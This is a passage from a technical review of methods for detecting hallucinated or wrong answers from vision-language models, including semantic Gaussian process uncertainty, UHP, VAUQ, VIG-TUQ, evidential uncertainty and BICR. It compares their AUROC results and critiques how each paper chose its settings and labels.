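Hoche and colleagues propose semantic Gaussian process uncertainty, a method that keeps the sampling but removes the entailment model. A small sentence encoder converts each of 20 sampled answers into an embedding, a vector that represents the answer's meaning. The system multiplies every pair of vectors to get a 20-by-20 table of similarities, then computes the table's eigenvalues, 20 numbers that summarise its structure.

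With a perfect encoder, two answers would have a similarity of 1 if they meant the same and 0 otherwise. The nonzero eigenvalues would then be the sizes of the groups, which are 3, 1 and 1 in the earlier umbrella example.

Real encoders only approximate this. In one test, Hoche and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write ten versions of one answer and five of another. The two largest eigenvalues averaged 8.41 and 3.96 instead of 10 and 5. With embeddings from Qwen's hidden states, they were further off, at 11.73 and 1.85.

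Because the eigenvalues are imperfect, Hoche and colleagues train a classifier to interpret them. The classifier is a Gaussian process, which bases its prediction on similar training examples and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Training requires correctness labels, which they got from a language model. Each label indicates whether most of the 20 answers were right, so the classifier's prediction applies to the whole set of samples rather than to one answer.

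The method's average AUROC across the four vision-language models was 0.788, compared with 0.755 for semantic entropy. It needed few labels. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VizWiz, its AUROC was 0.848 after training on 100 examples, 0.851 after 200 and 0.858 with the full training set. Because the method uses only the text of the answers, a classifier trained on one model's answers can also work on another's. On OK-VQA, a classifier trained on answers from a LLaVA model had an AUROC of 0.836 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers, compared with 0.841 for one trained on Qwen's own.

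Replacing the entailment checks saved little time. Scoring 20 finished answers on OK-VQA took 0.66 seconds, compared with 0.72 seconds for semantic entropy. Needing fewer samples may save more. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on OK-VQA, the method scored 0.811 with five samples, about the same as semantic entropy with 20 (0.807). This comparison covers only one model and one dataset.

The method flagged some wrong answers that the model had repeated often. On a set of small photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer at least ten times out of 20 for 4,058 images, and the classifier correctly assigned low confidence to 304 of these. But up to ten of the 20 answers could differ from the repeated one. If all 20 answers are identical, the eigenvalues are 20 followed by zeros whether the answer is right or wrong, so the classifier gives both the same score.

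### Paying for both samples and labels

Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *UHP Detection* that a single consistency score discards useful information, so they combine several scores in a trained classifier. Their method works only for yes-or-no questions, so it needs no entailment model, but it does need repeated calls and labelled answers.

A small language model first turns the question into a statement and its negation, such as "There is a cat in the image" and "There is no cat in the image". The vision-language model then judges whether each is true, first across ten altered versions of the image and separately across four rewordings of the statement. This produces four groups of verdicts, two for each statement.

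For each group, the method computes the share of verdicts that fit the model's original answer and the share of pairs of verdicts that agree. Suppose the model said there was a cat. Over the ten altered images, it accepts "There is a cat" nine times but rejects "There is no cat" only three times. The shares that fit the original answer are 0.9 and 0.3, and the shares of agreeing pairs are 0.80 and 0.53. Six more features measure differences between groups, such as the gap of 0.6 between 0.9 and 0.3, for a total of 14 features.

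The negated statements can expose a model that tends to answer "yes" regardless of content, because it would answer "yes" to both the reworded questions and the negated statements. With Qwen2.5-VL, AUROC on AMBER fell from 84.5 to 73.5 when Ezzati and colleagues removed the negated statements, although this also reduced the number of verdicts.

The full version makes 30 calls to the vision-language model and three to the small language model. A smaller version uses two altered images and two rewordings, and makes ten calls to the vision-language model. Each dataset provided 2,000 labelled questions, of which 1,600 were used to train and choose the classifier. The table gives AUROC in percent on AMBER. The last column shows the full version after training on PhD, a different set of yes-or-no questions.

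| Model | VL-Uncertainty | UHP, 10 calls | UHP, 30 calls | UHP, 30 calls, trained on PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 54.7 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.1 | 81.7 | 84.5 | 80.5 |
| InternVL-4B | 62.6 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 77.7 |

VL-Uncertainty is a weak comparison here because yes-or-no answers can form so few groups. The paper also compares the ten-call version with other methods that use ten or eleven calls, but the table labelled AMBER contains those methods' results on PhD. With the correct AMBER figures, the ten-call version still beats the best of them by 5.6 points on Qwen2.5-VL and 13.8 on InternVL-4B.

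The results on PhD are less consistent. The full version scored 79.1 with Qwen2.5-VL and 72.3 with InternVL-4B, but 60.5 with InstructBLIP-7B. Average token entropy, which uses a single answer, scored 63.2 with that model. Training on AMBER and testing on PhD reduced the score with Qwen2.5-VL from 79.1 to 67.8, so a user with new questions may need new labels as well as the repeated calls.

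## Can an answer be judged without labels, resampling or an entailment model?

Token entropy, the spread of a model's next-word probabilities, is the least computationally demanding way to judge a single answer, because the model computes those probabilities anyway. Park and colleagues tested it on ViLP. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUROC was 83.2 on ordinary pictures but 48.4, slightly worse than guessing, on pictures that contradict expectations. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 68.4 to 44.5. Park and colleagues designed VAUQ to correct this failure without sampling more answers.

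### Confidence that comes from the question

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, built ViLP from 300 questions with three pictures each. One picture fits the answer the question suggests, and the other two contradict it. For example, one question asks for the tall animal with the longest neck. Most people would guess a giraffe, but one of the contradicting pictures shows a different long-necked animal, such as an elephant or a camel. Such scenes don't exist, so they made them with image generators. Before each question, they also put a statement that hints at the expected answer.

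Without any picture, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 92% of the questions with hints and 71% without them, and almost never gave the answers that fit the contradicting pictures. When shown those pictures, people answered correctly 98% of the time, GPT-4o 66% and LLaVA-1.5-7B 30%. LLaVA scored 71% on the pictures that fit expectations. These models are old, but *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) finds that current ones may still fail to use visible evidence that conflicts with what they have learned, even with tools for examining the image.

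Entropy fails on the contradicting pictures because of the language prior. When a picture fits expectations, the text and image favour the same answer, and an uncertain answer is more likely to be wrong. When the text and image conflict, a model that ignores the image can wrongly answer "giraffe" with high confidence. A model that uses the image may divide its probability between "giraffe" and "elephant", so its correct answer can have higher entropy than the other model's wrong one.

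### How VAUQ scores an answer

VAUQ checks whether the model becomes less certain of its answer when it can no longer use the most relevant parts of the image. It starts with the average entropy over the answer's M tokens:

H = −(1/M) Σᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y) log pᵢ(y),

where pᵢ(y) is the probability of token y at position i. The method then takes four steps:

1. For each image patch, add up the attention weights from all the answer's tokens. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this covers every head in layers 10 to 25.
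2. Hide a set share of the patches, starting with those that received the most attention. The picture itself stays the same, but the model can no longer attend to these patches.
3. Run the same answer through the model again and compute its entropy, H_hidden.
4. Subtract the original entropy to get the image-information score, H_hidden − H.

The final score is

s = H − α(H_hidden − H) = (1 + α)H − αH_hidden,

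where the weight α sets how much the image-information score counts. A higher s means that the answer is more likely to be hallucinated.

Suppose a user asks a model for the colour of a red car in one photograph and a green banana in another. For the car, the model correctly answers "red", with a probability of 0.8, and gives "orange" the other 0.2. When the car is hidden, "red" and "orange" each have a probability of 0.5. For the banana, the model wrongly answers "yellow", with a probability of 0.9, and gives "green" the other 0.1. Hiding the banana raises the probability of "yellow" to 0.95. The table uses natural logarithms.

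| Answer | H | H_hidden | Image-information score | s with α = 0.1 | s with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" (right) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| "Yellow" (wrong) | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Entropy alone makes "red" look more suspicious. VAUQ reverses the order only when α is above about 0.55, so the result can depend heavily on α.

The image-information score measures whether the model used the image, not whether it read the image correctly. If a model miscounts two dogs as three, hiding the dogs may make it less certain, and VAUQ would then treat the wrong answer as grounded. The score also gives no credit to a right answer that comes from the language prior.

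### Results on four benchmarks

Park and colleagues compared VAUQ with eight other methods on four models. Each cell in the table shows VAUQ's AUROC in percent, followed by that of the best other method for that model and benchmark.

| Model | ViLP | MMVet | VisualCoT | CVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.0 / 63.7 | 81.5 / 82.3 | 77.8 / 75.1 | 73.2 / 71.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.5 / 63.5 | 88.6 / 86.4 | 80.2 / 77.7 | 68.3 / 67.9 |
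| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.1 / 61.3 | 78.3 / 76.6 | 68.0 / 65.0 | 69.8 / 69.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.2 / 67.4 | 75.8 / 75.7 | 77.2 / 74.5 | 74.7 / 73.7 |

VAUQ was best in 14 of the 16 cases. VL-Uncertainty beat it in the other two, MMVet with LLaVA-1.5-7B and ViLP with InternVL3.5-8B. The MMVet loss is small for a benchmark of 218 questions. The ViLP loss matters more because ViLP tests the problem VAUQ was designed to solve. VAUQ's largest lead, 13.3 points, was also on ViLP, with LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the other 15 cases, it scored an average of 1.6 points more than the best alternative. On HallusionBench, which also tests misleading images, it led by 1.9 points with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

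The ViLP results for each kind of picture show what the two parts of the score contribute.

| Score | LLaVA, ordinary | LLaVA, contradicting | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 83.2 | 48.4 | 68.4 | 44.5 |
| Image-information score | 60.9 | 75.2 | 56.5 | 63.0 |
| VAUQ | 83.6 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 60.1 |

VAUQ is nearly as accurate as entropy on ordinary pictures and recovers most of the accuracy that entropy loses on pictures that contradict expectations. On those pictures, however, the image-information score does better alone than combined with entropy. The best weighting of the two therefore depends on whether a picture fits expectations, which a user who needs a detector is unlikely to know.

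For both models, VAUQ's overall ViLP score equals the average of its scores on the two kinds of picture (77.0 and 64.1). If Park and colleagues computed it by averaging, the score leaves out comparisons between a wrong answer about a contradicting picture and a right answer about an ordinary one. A system that receives both kinds of picture has to rank such answers against each other.

Plain entropy scores 65.8 on the same average with LLaVA, higher than any of the eight methods in the main comparison, which leaves it out. VAUQ therefore beats entropy on ViLP by about 11 points with LLaVA and 8 with Qwen. The main results don't show how much the image-information score adds on the other three benchmarks.

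VAUQ took 0.73 seconds per ViLP question with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 2.16 seconds with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 5% and 11% of VL-Uncertainty's times. It is fast because the second run processes all the words of the existing answer at once instead of generating a new one.

### Does it matter which patches are hidden?

VisualCoT marks the region of each image that contains the evidence for the answer. Park and colleagues used these marks to test whether attention finds the right patches. The table gives AUROC in percent for four versions of VAUQ.

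| What the second run hides | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 73.3 | 65.1 | 74.0 |
| The whole image | 75.2 | 66.9 | 75.9 |
| The most attended patches | 77.8 | 68.0 | 77.2 |
| The marked evidence region | 78.6 | 69.2 | 77.7 |

Using attention to locate the evidence scored within about a point of using the marked regions, so a better way of locating it would add little. Hiding the whole image, which needs no attention weights, scored only 1.1 to 2.6 points lower. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to background details that affect the model's certainty but are irrelevant to the question.

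VAUQ uses attention only to select which image patches to hide, then measures the effect of hiding them, whereas SVAR treats low attention to the image as a sign of hallucination.

VAUQ doesn't need to locate the evidence very precisely, since it often hides more than half of the image. On ViLP, it hides 60% of the patches for LLaVA-1.5-7B, or about 346 of 576. It can still miss the evidence when a picture has several prominent objects. In one failure that Park and colleagues describe, attention missed some of the relevant information. The model can then remain confident because the evidence it needs is still visible, and VAUQ may wrongly attribute that confidence to the language prior.

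### Is VAUQ really label-free?

Park and colleagues describe VAUQ as free of both training and labels. It needs no training, but they chose α and the share of hidden patches on a held-out validation set, separately for each model and benchmark. Choosing the settings that best separate right answers from wrong ones requires labels for which answers are right. The table shows α first, then the share of hidden patches.

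| Model | ViLP | MMVet | VisualCoT | CVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.6, 60% | 0.6, 40% | 0.3, 60% | 1.2, 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.5, 20% | 0.4, 30% | 0.2, 60% | 1.2, 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.8, 80% | 0.1, 60% | 0.1, 50% | 2.0, 60% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5, 70% | 0.1, 50% | 0.1, 50% | 0.2, 60% |

The best α varies by a factor of 20 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone. For both newer models on MMVet and VisualCoT, α is 0.1, which makes the score 1.1H − 0.1H_hidden. This is probably close to plain entropy, so the image-information score may contribute little to VAUQ's good results there.

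Park and colleagues tested how well settings chosen on one benchmark work on the others, using LLaVA-1.5-7B. On CVBench, VAUQ scored 72.3 with the settings from MMVet and 73.2 with CVBench's own, both above VL-Uncertainty's 71.1. But LLaVA's settings for these two benchmarks are fairly similar. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be a harder test, because its best α is 0.1 on MMVet and 2.0 on CVBench, and VAUQ leads by only 0.1 points on CVBench.

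Someone could use a moderate α, such as 0.5 to 1, without any labels and expect to lose some accuracy. They would still need some labelled answers to set a threshold, because the score has no fixed range and can be negative.

VAUQ also needs the model's attention weights and token probabilities, and a way to block attention to chosen patches, so it doesn't work with closed models. The evidence covers a narrow range of models and answers. Seifi and colleagues note that VAUQ was tested on short answers and on models with at most 13 billion parameters. Park and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before they answer.

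### Giving more weight to words that depend on the image

VAUQ averages entropy over every token, so one uncertain word can have little effect on the score of a long answer. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) proposes VIG-TUQ, which gives more weight to tokens that depend on the image. It measures this dependence by how much the token's probabilities change when the image is removed and by how much of the token's attention goes to the image. It scales each measure to add up to 1 over the answer, then multiplies each token's entropy by a weighted combination of its two scaled values. The score is the sum of these products.

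Suppose the words in the answer "It is red" have entropies of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and combined shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The ordinary average entropy is 0.30, while the weighted score is 0.58 because "red" has most of the weight.

The table gives AUROC averaged over seven models, and the mean time to generate and score an answer.

| Method | OK-VQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
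| Token entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 1.01 |
| VIG-TUQ | 0.653 | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.631 | 1.37 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.664 | 0.649 | 0.652 | 0.632 | 4.69 |

VIG-TUQ improved on token entropy by 0.02 to 0.04 and did about as well as semantic entropy while taking less than a third of the time. But it can't correct the failure on ViLP for single-token answers. The only token has a share of 1 on both measures, so VIG-TUQ ranks these answers exactly as entropy does, and a confident "yellow" still gets a low uncertainty score even if it is wrong.

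VIG-TUQ also has settings that the researchers tuned for each model and dataset. When they instead used the same settings across all four datasets for each model, the average gain over token entropy fell from 0.029 to 0.023. They evidently still tuned these shared settings on the same datasets, so the result doesn't show how well the settings would work on new kinds of question.

### Evidence for and against the same word

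Another single-answer method checks for contradictory evidence inside the model. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) applies Dempster–Shafer theory, which combines evidence from several sources. Unlike ordinary probability, the theory allows part of the belief from a source to remain unassigned.

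In their introductory example, several people report whether a light is on. One assigns 0.6 to "on" and 0.2 to "off", leaving 0.2 unassigned. Another assigns 0.1 to "on" and 0.8 to "off", leaving 0.1 unassigned. The unassigned belief measures each person's ignorance. The conflict between them is found by multiplying their beliefs in opposite answers and adding the products, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

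Evidential uncertainty quantification (EUQ) treats each number in the last hidden state as a source of evidence. To choose the next token, a model multiplies each of these numbers by a weight for every token in the vocabulary and adds up the results. EUQ adjusts the contributions so that they assume no more than the evidence supports. It then adds up the positive contributions to token j as evidence for it, e⁺ⱼ, and the negative ones as evidence against it, e⁻ⱼ. With J tokens in the vocabulary, it computes

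support for j = (exp(e⁺ⱼ) − 1) / (Σ exp(e⁺) − J + 1),

opposition to j = 1 − exp(−e⁻ⱼ) / (1 − Π(1 − exp(−e⁻))),

where the sum Σ and the product Π run over all tokens. Conflict is support times opposition, added up over all tokens. Ignorance is the sum of exp(−e⁻ⱼ), which is high when there is little evidence against any token. The score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens.

Entropy can't make this distinction because the model's probabilities depend only on the difference between the evidence for and against each word.

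| Evidence for and against "yellow" | Evidence for and against "green" | Probability of "yellow" | Entropy | Conflict | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The model's confidence in "yellow" is 88% in both cases, but only the second case has strong evidence on both sides. Huang and colleagues argue that hallucinations tend to come from conflicting evidence, while failures on unfamiliar kinds of image tend to come from ignorance.

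They tested this on object and relation questions from POPE and R-Bench. The table gives AUROC. Predictive entropy is a score based on token probabilities.

| Model | Predictive entropy | Conflict | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.716 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.742 | 0.802 | 0.591 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.755 | 0.611 | 0.768 |
| MoF-Models-7B | 0.701 | 0.855 | 0.553 |
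| Average | 0.742 | 0.761 | 0.657 |

On average, conflict beat predictive entropy by only 0.019. The paper's main reported gain of about 0.10 also covers attempts to bypass safety rules, images altered to fool the model, and unfamiliar image styles. On InternVL2.5-8B, conflict did much worse than entropy, and ignorance was the better measure. EUQ therefore doesn't fully avoid labels either, because someone with a new model would need labelled answers to choose between conflict and ignorance.

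Most of EUQ's success was on questions about objects. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, conflict scored 0.908 on POPE, which asks about objects, but only 0.501 on R-Bench's questions about relations. It scored 0.518 on R-Bench with DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, and both R-Bench scores are close to guessing. All the hallucination tests used questions with fixed options, so they don't show how well EUQ works on free-form answers. With the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, conflict scored 0.817 and predictive entropy scored 0.783, similar to the averages for the smaller models.

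EUQ took about 0.001 seconds per answer to compute conflict, compared with 0.1 seconds to generate the answer. Like VAUQ, it needs access to the model's internals.

An earlier version gives more reason for caution. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored each answer by its highest token conflict. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC was 0.59 with LLaVA-1.5, 0.67 with mPLUG-Owl2 and 0.58 with mPLUG-Owl3. Sampling several answers and checking their agreement did better with LLaVA-1.5 (0.65) and mPLUG-Owl3 (0.68).

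One of the simpler baselines, the sum of an answer's log probabilities, may have worked even better than conflict. The sum is higher when the model is more confident, so its sign must be reversed before it can serve as an uncertainty score. The reported AUROCs of 0.24, 0.34 and 0.25 suggest that the researchers didn't reverse it. Doing so would give 0.76, 0.66 and 0.75, far better than conflict on two models and almost equal on the third.

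*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), by a separate group, used EUQ for the harder task of finding which words in an answer are hallucinated. EUQ's F1 score was only 0.20 to 0.24, depending on how the researchers had produced the answers.

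## Which methods hold up when compared on the same answers?

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, each with different models, questions and thresholds. Two studies from 2026 compare many methods side by side. Seifi and colleagues measure how well each method picks out wrong answers. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly measures how well each method separates unclear photographs and questions from clear ones. These targets differ because a model can answer an unclear question correctly or a clear one wrongly.

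### Twelve models and six sets of questions

Seifi and colleagues tested twelve open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, covering three sizes each of InternVL2, InternVL3.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. Each model answered at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4o compared the answer with a reference. The questions call for answers of different lengths:

- Short answers come from ScienceQA and MMMU, which are multiple-choice, and from MM-Vet with an instruction to give only the final answer.
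- Sentence-length answers come from 200 questions in FSVQA, a dataset that expects complete sentences.
- Long answers come from LLaVA-Bench and from the MM-Vet questions again, this time with an instruction to answer in detail.

None of the methods needs training. VL-Uncertainty, which blurs the image and rewords the question, used ten altered versions instead of its original five.

With P(true), the model judges its own answer. The prompt contains the question, the answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, P(true) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the uncertainty score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. This takes one extra run and access to token probabilities. Stated confidence is less useful because the models gave the maximum confidence in 81% of usable replies.

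Token entropy depends heavily on temperature. A model divides its logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a choice of 60% "red" and 40% "orange" at temperature 1 becomes about 98% and 2% at temperature 0.1. Seifi and colleagues compute entropy after discarding tokens outside the top 90% of probability. At temperature 0.1, this removes "orange" and leaves an entropy of exactly zero. The same happens to any two-way choice in which the more likely token has more than about 55% at temperature 1, so many right and wrong answers probably tie at zero.

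To fix this, they generate a second answer at temperature 1, use it only to measure entropy, and keep the value for the most uncertain token. They argue that the second run is necessary because changing one token changes the distribution for every later token. But a one-token answer has no earlier tokens to change, so the raw logits from the first run should give almost the same score without a second run.

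Kernel language entropy uses the same ten samples as semantic entropy but doesn't force them into groups. Each pair of answers gets a weight of 0, 1 or 2, the number of directions in which one entails the other. The method puts these weights in a matrix L, with minus the weight for each pair and each answer's total weight on the diagonal, and computes

K = exp(−0.3L) / trace(exp(−0.3L)).

Here exp is the matrix exponential, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The eigenvalues λ of K add up to 1, and the score is −Σ λ log λ. The table shows this score for four sets of ten answers, using natural logarithms. Semantic entropy uses each group's share of the samples.

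| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All "a dog" | 0 | 0.15 |
| Five "a dog", five "a small dog" | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Five "a dog", five "a cat" | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Ten unrelated answers | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Unlike semantic entropy, kernel language entropy gives a contradiction more than twice the score of an added detail.

### Results for wrong answers

The table shows AUROC averaged over the twelve models. The cost is the number of times the vision-language model runs, including the run that produces the answer.

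| Method | Cost | Short | Sentence | Long | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| VL-Uncertainty, ten samples | 11 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
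| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

VL-Uncertainty and semantic entropy reach the same average as P(true) but need more than five times as many model runs. The difference in compute is even larger, because this count leaves out the entailment model and because P(true)'s extra run only has to produce "A" or "B".

Altering the input brought no benefit over plain resampling. In a separate test on part of the data, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.67. It stayed at 0.67 with blurred images and fell to 0.66 with reworded questions. VL-Uncertainty, which uses both changes, also had an AUROC of 0.67. In the VL-Uncertainty paper's own tests on MM-Vet, the method was 6.5 points ahead of semantic entropy in detection accuracy. Averaged over newer models, with a threshold fitted to each method, the two scored 68.8% and 68.7%.

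### Why the best method changes with answer length

MM-Vet gives the clearest evidence, because the models answered the same 218 questions briefly and then at length. Accuracy barely changed (55.4% and 54.6%), but the AUROC of several methods did change.

| Method | Brief answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.72 |
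| Kernel language entropy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The most uncertain token often decides whether a short answer is right, but in a long answer it may only reflect a choice between "shows" and "depicts". P(true) performs better on longer answers, and Seifi and colleagues suggest that this is because a single word gives the model too little to judge.

Resampling has the opposite problem with multiple-choice questions. Ten samples form an average of only 1.4 groups on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU, compared with 5.6 on MM-Vet. Many multiple-choice questions therefore get a semantic entropy of zero.

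The answer options themselves matter less. When the researchers removed them from ScienceQA and MMMU, accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, but AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 for token entropy at temperature 1, from 0.74 to 0.80 for semantic entropy, and from 0.73 to 0.81 for kernel language entropy. The last two probably improved because sampled answers can vary more when they are free-form.

The evidence on sentence-length answers is more limited because it comes from 200 questions in one dataset. Some of these questions can hardly be answered from a picture, such as whether a cat is mad. The results for long answers are also flawed because generation stopped at 170 tokens. The Qwen3-VL models reached this limit on almost every long question, so GPT-4o judged many unfinished answers.

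### Larger models judge their own answers better

P(true) is the only one of the main scores whose ranking clearly improves with model size. Its average AUROC over all six sets rises from 0.66 for the 2-billion-parameter models to 0.71 for those with 7 or 8 billion and 0.75 for those with 26 billion or more. Kernel language entropy stays between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers, the order reverses:

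| Method, long answers | 2 billion | 7–8 billion | 26–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(true) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

P(true) can also catch errors that resampling can't. When asked whether a door was made of wool or metal, Qwen3-VL-32B chose the wrong option in every sample, with zero token entropy. When it was then shown its own answer, it gave "false" a probability of almost 1.

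### A router based on answer length

Seifi and colleagues combine the low-compute methods in a router that counts the words in the answer. For five words or fewer, it uses the highest token entropy at temperature 1. For longer answers, it uses P(true). A calibration step converts both scores into error probabilities, so that the system can rank short and long answers together. The router has an average AUROC of 0.74, the same as kernel language entropy, but runs the model twice instead of eleven times.

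An optional third run repeats the question and tells the model to reply "unknown" if it can't answer confidently. If the model replies "unknown", the system ranks its original answer as more suspicious than any other. This raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81 on short answers, from 0.72 to 0.79 on sentence-length ones and from 0.73 to 0.74 on long ones. The overall average becomes 0.79, the best in the comparison.

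The router needs no training in the usual sense, but calibrating it takes up to 60 labeled answers per benchmark for each model. These answers come from the same benchmarks used for testing. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, so apparently all of them were used for both calibration and testing. The router might help less on a different mix of questions.

### Does flagging beat never flagging?

A system that never flags an answer has a detection accuracy equal to the model's own accuracy. Seifi and colleagues used the mixed calibration answers to choose one threshold per model and method, then applied it to every benchmark. For the router, they chose one threshold for each range of answer lengths. The table shows detection accuracy in percent.

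| Method | Short | Sentence | Long | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flagging | 62.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| P(true) | 64.3 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 67.8 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 67.1 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 67.0 |
| Kernel language entropy | 73.4 | 63.7 | 68.8 | 70.2 |
| Router with the "unknown" run | 77.2 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 74.6 |

On the 200 sentence-length questions, VL-Uncertainty makes the right decision about 126 times, fewer than the roughly 137 times that never flagging an answer would be right. VL-Uncertainty still ranks these answers better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61, so much of the shortfall must come from a threshold that doesn't suit them.

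The averages for short answers hide similar failures. The models get 84.9% of ScienceQA right, so VL-Uncertainty's detection accuracy of 85.1% is barely better than accepting every answer. On MMMU, the models get 45.8% right, so flagging every answer would score 54.2%, while semantic entropy and VL-Uncertainty score at most 50.7%.

### Why the researchers call no method ready for safe use

Seifi and colleagues also measured coverage at a risk of 20%, which they consider a loose limit.

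| Answers | Best single method | Coverage at 20% risk | Coverage with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Kernel language entropy | 51% | 78% |
| Sentence | P(true) | 65% | 86% |
| Long | P(true) | 36% | 70% |

Even if one in five released answers were allowed to be wrong, a system would have to withhold almost two thirds of its long answers. The router doesn't help much, with coverage of 49%, 68% and 36%. Its "unknown" run raises AUROC by 0.05 but leaves average coverage at 48%. This run ranks doubtful answers lower, but evidently the system would have withheld most of them anyway.

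The remaining obstacle is wrong answers that receive low uncertainty scores. Converting the scores into better probabilities can't remove these errors, because it only preserves the scores' order or gives neighbouring scores the same value. A stronger model helps more. Averaged over the three leading scores, coverage ranges from 20% for Qwen2-VL-2B to 61% for InternVL3.5-38B, largely because the stronger model makes fewer errors. AUROC varies much less between models, from 0.67 to 0.75.

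### A probe trained with a blacked-out image

Seifi and colleagues left out trained probes. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, compare several, including their own blind-image contrastive ranking (BICR). BICR tries to give less confidence to answers that the model could have produced without the image. Its training has four steps:

1. The vision-language model answers a question, and GPT-5-mini marks the answer right or wrong.
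2. The model processes the question twice without answering, once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. The system stores the last layer's hidden state at the end of each prompt.
3. A small neural network converts each hidden state into a confidence that the answer is right, c_real and c_black.
4. Training adjusts this network to minimise the cross-entropy of c_real, plus β times its squared error, plus λ times a ranking penalty.

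The ranking penalty applies only to right answers and equals

max(0, γ − (c_real − c_black)),

where γ is the required gap. With γ at 0.2, confidences of 0.80 and 0.75 give a penalty of 0.15, while 0.80 and 0.50 give none. The penalty pushes the probe towards features of the hidden state that change when the image disappears. The black image is necessary only in training, so in use BICR costs no more than an ordinary probe and can score a question before the model answers.

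Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained it on 20,000 labelled GQA answers for each of five models, then tested it on 30,514 questions. Of these, 41% were new GQA questions and 30% came from POPE. The rest were college-level problems, questions about medical images and financial charts, and 60 open-ended questions.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| BICR | 0.786 |
| Same kind of probe, cross-entropy only | 0.766 |
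| InternalInspector (a probe on signals from all layers) | 0.749 |
| SAPLMA | 0.729 |
| Prompt ensembles | 0.600 |
| P(true) | 0.557 |

The black image improves BICR only modestly. Removing the ranking penalty lowered AUROC by 0.033, while a probe trained with only cross-entropy and tuned separately scored 0.021 below BICR. The smaller figure is probably the fairer estimate, since a probe may need different settings without the penalty. With Gemma-3-27B, the gap was only 0.005.

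The probes' lead over P(true) is much larger, but it can't be compared directly with Seifi and colleagues' results. Khanmohammadi and colleagues pooled all the questions for each model before computing AUROC, so a probe scores higher if it recognises which questions come from harder datasets. Seifi and colleagues averaged the AUROCs of separate benchmarks, which removes this advantage. Like HALP's probes, BICR reads the hidden state before the model answers, so it can't tell right from wrong answers to the same question.

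### Unclear inputs instead of wrong answers

Wang and colleagues ran BICR and VL-Uncertainty on the same questions from VizWiz, the collection of photographs and questions from blind people. Five annotators had already marked why people gave different answers to each question. From these marks and a check by experts, the researchers built four sets:

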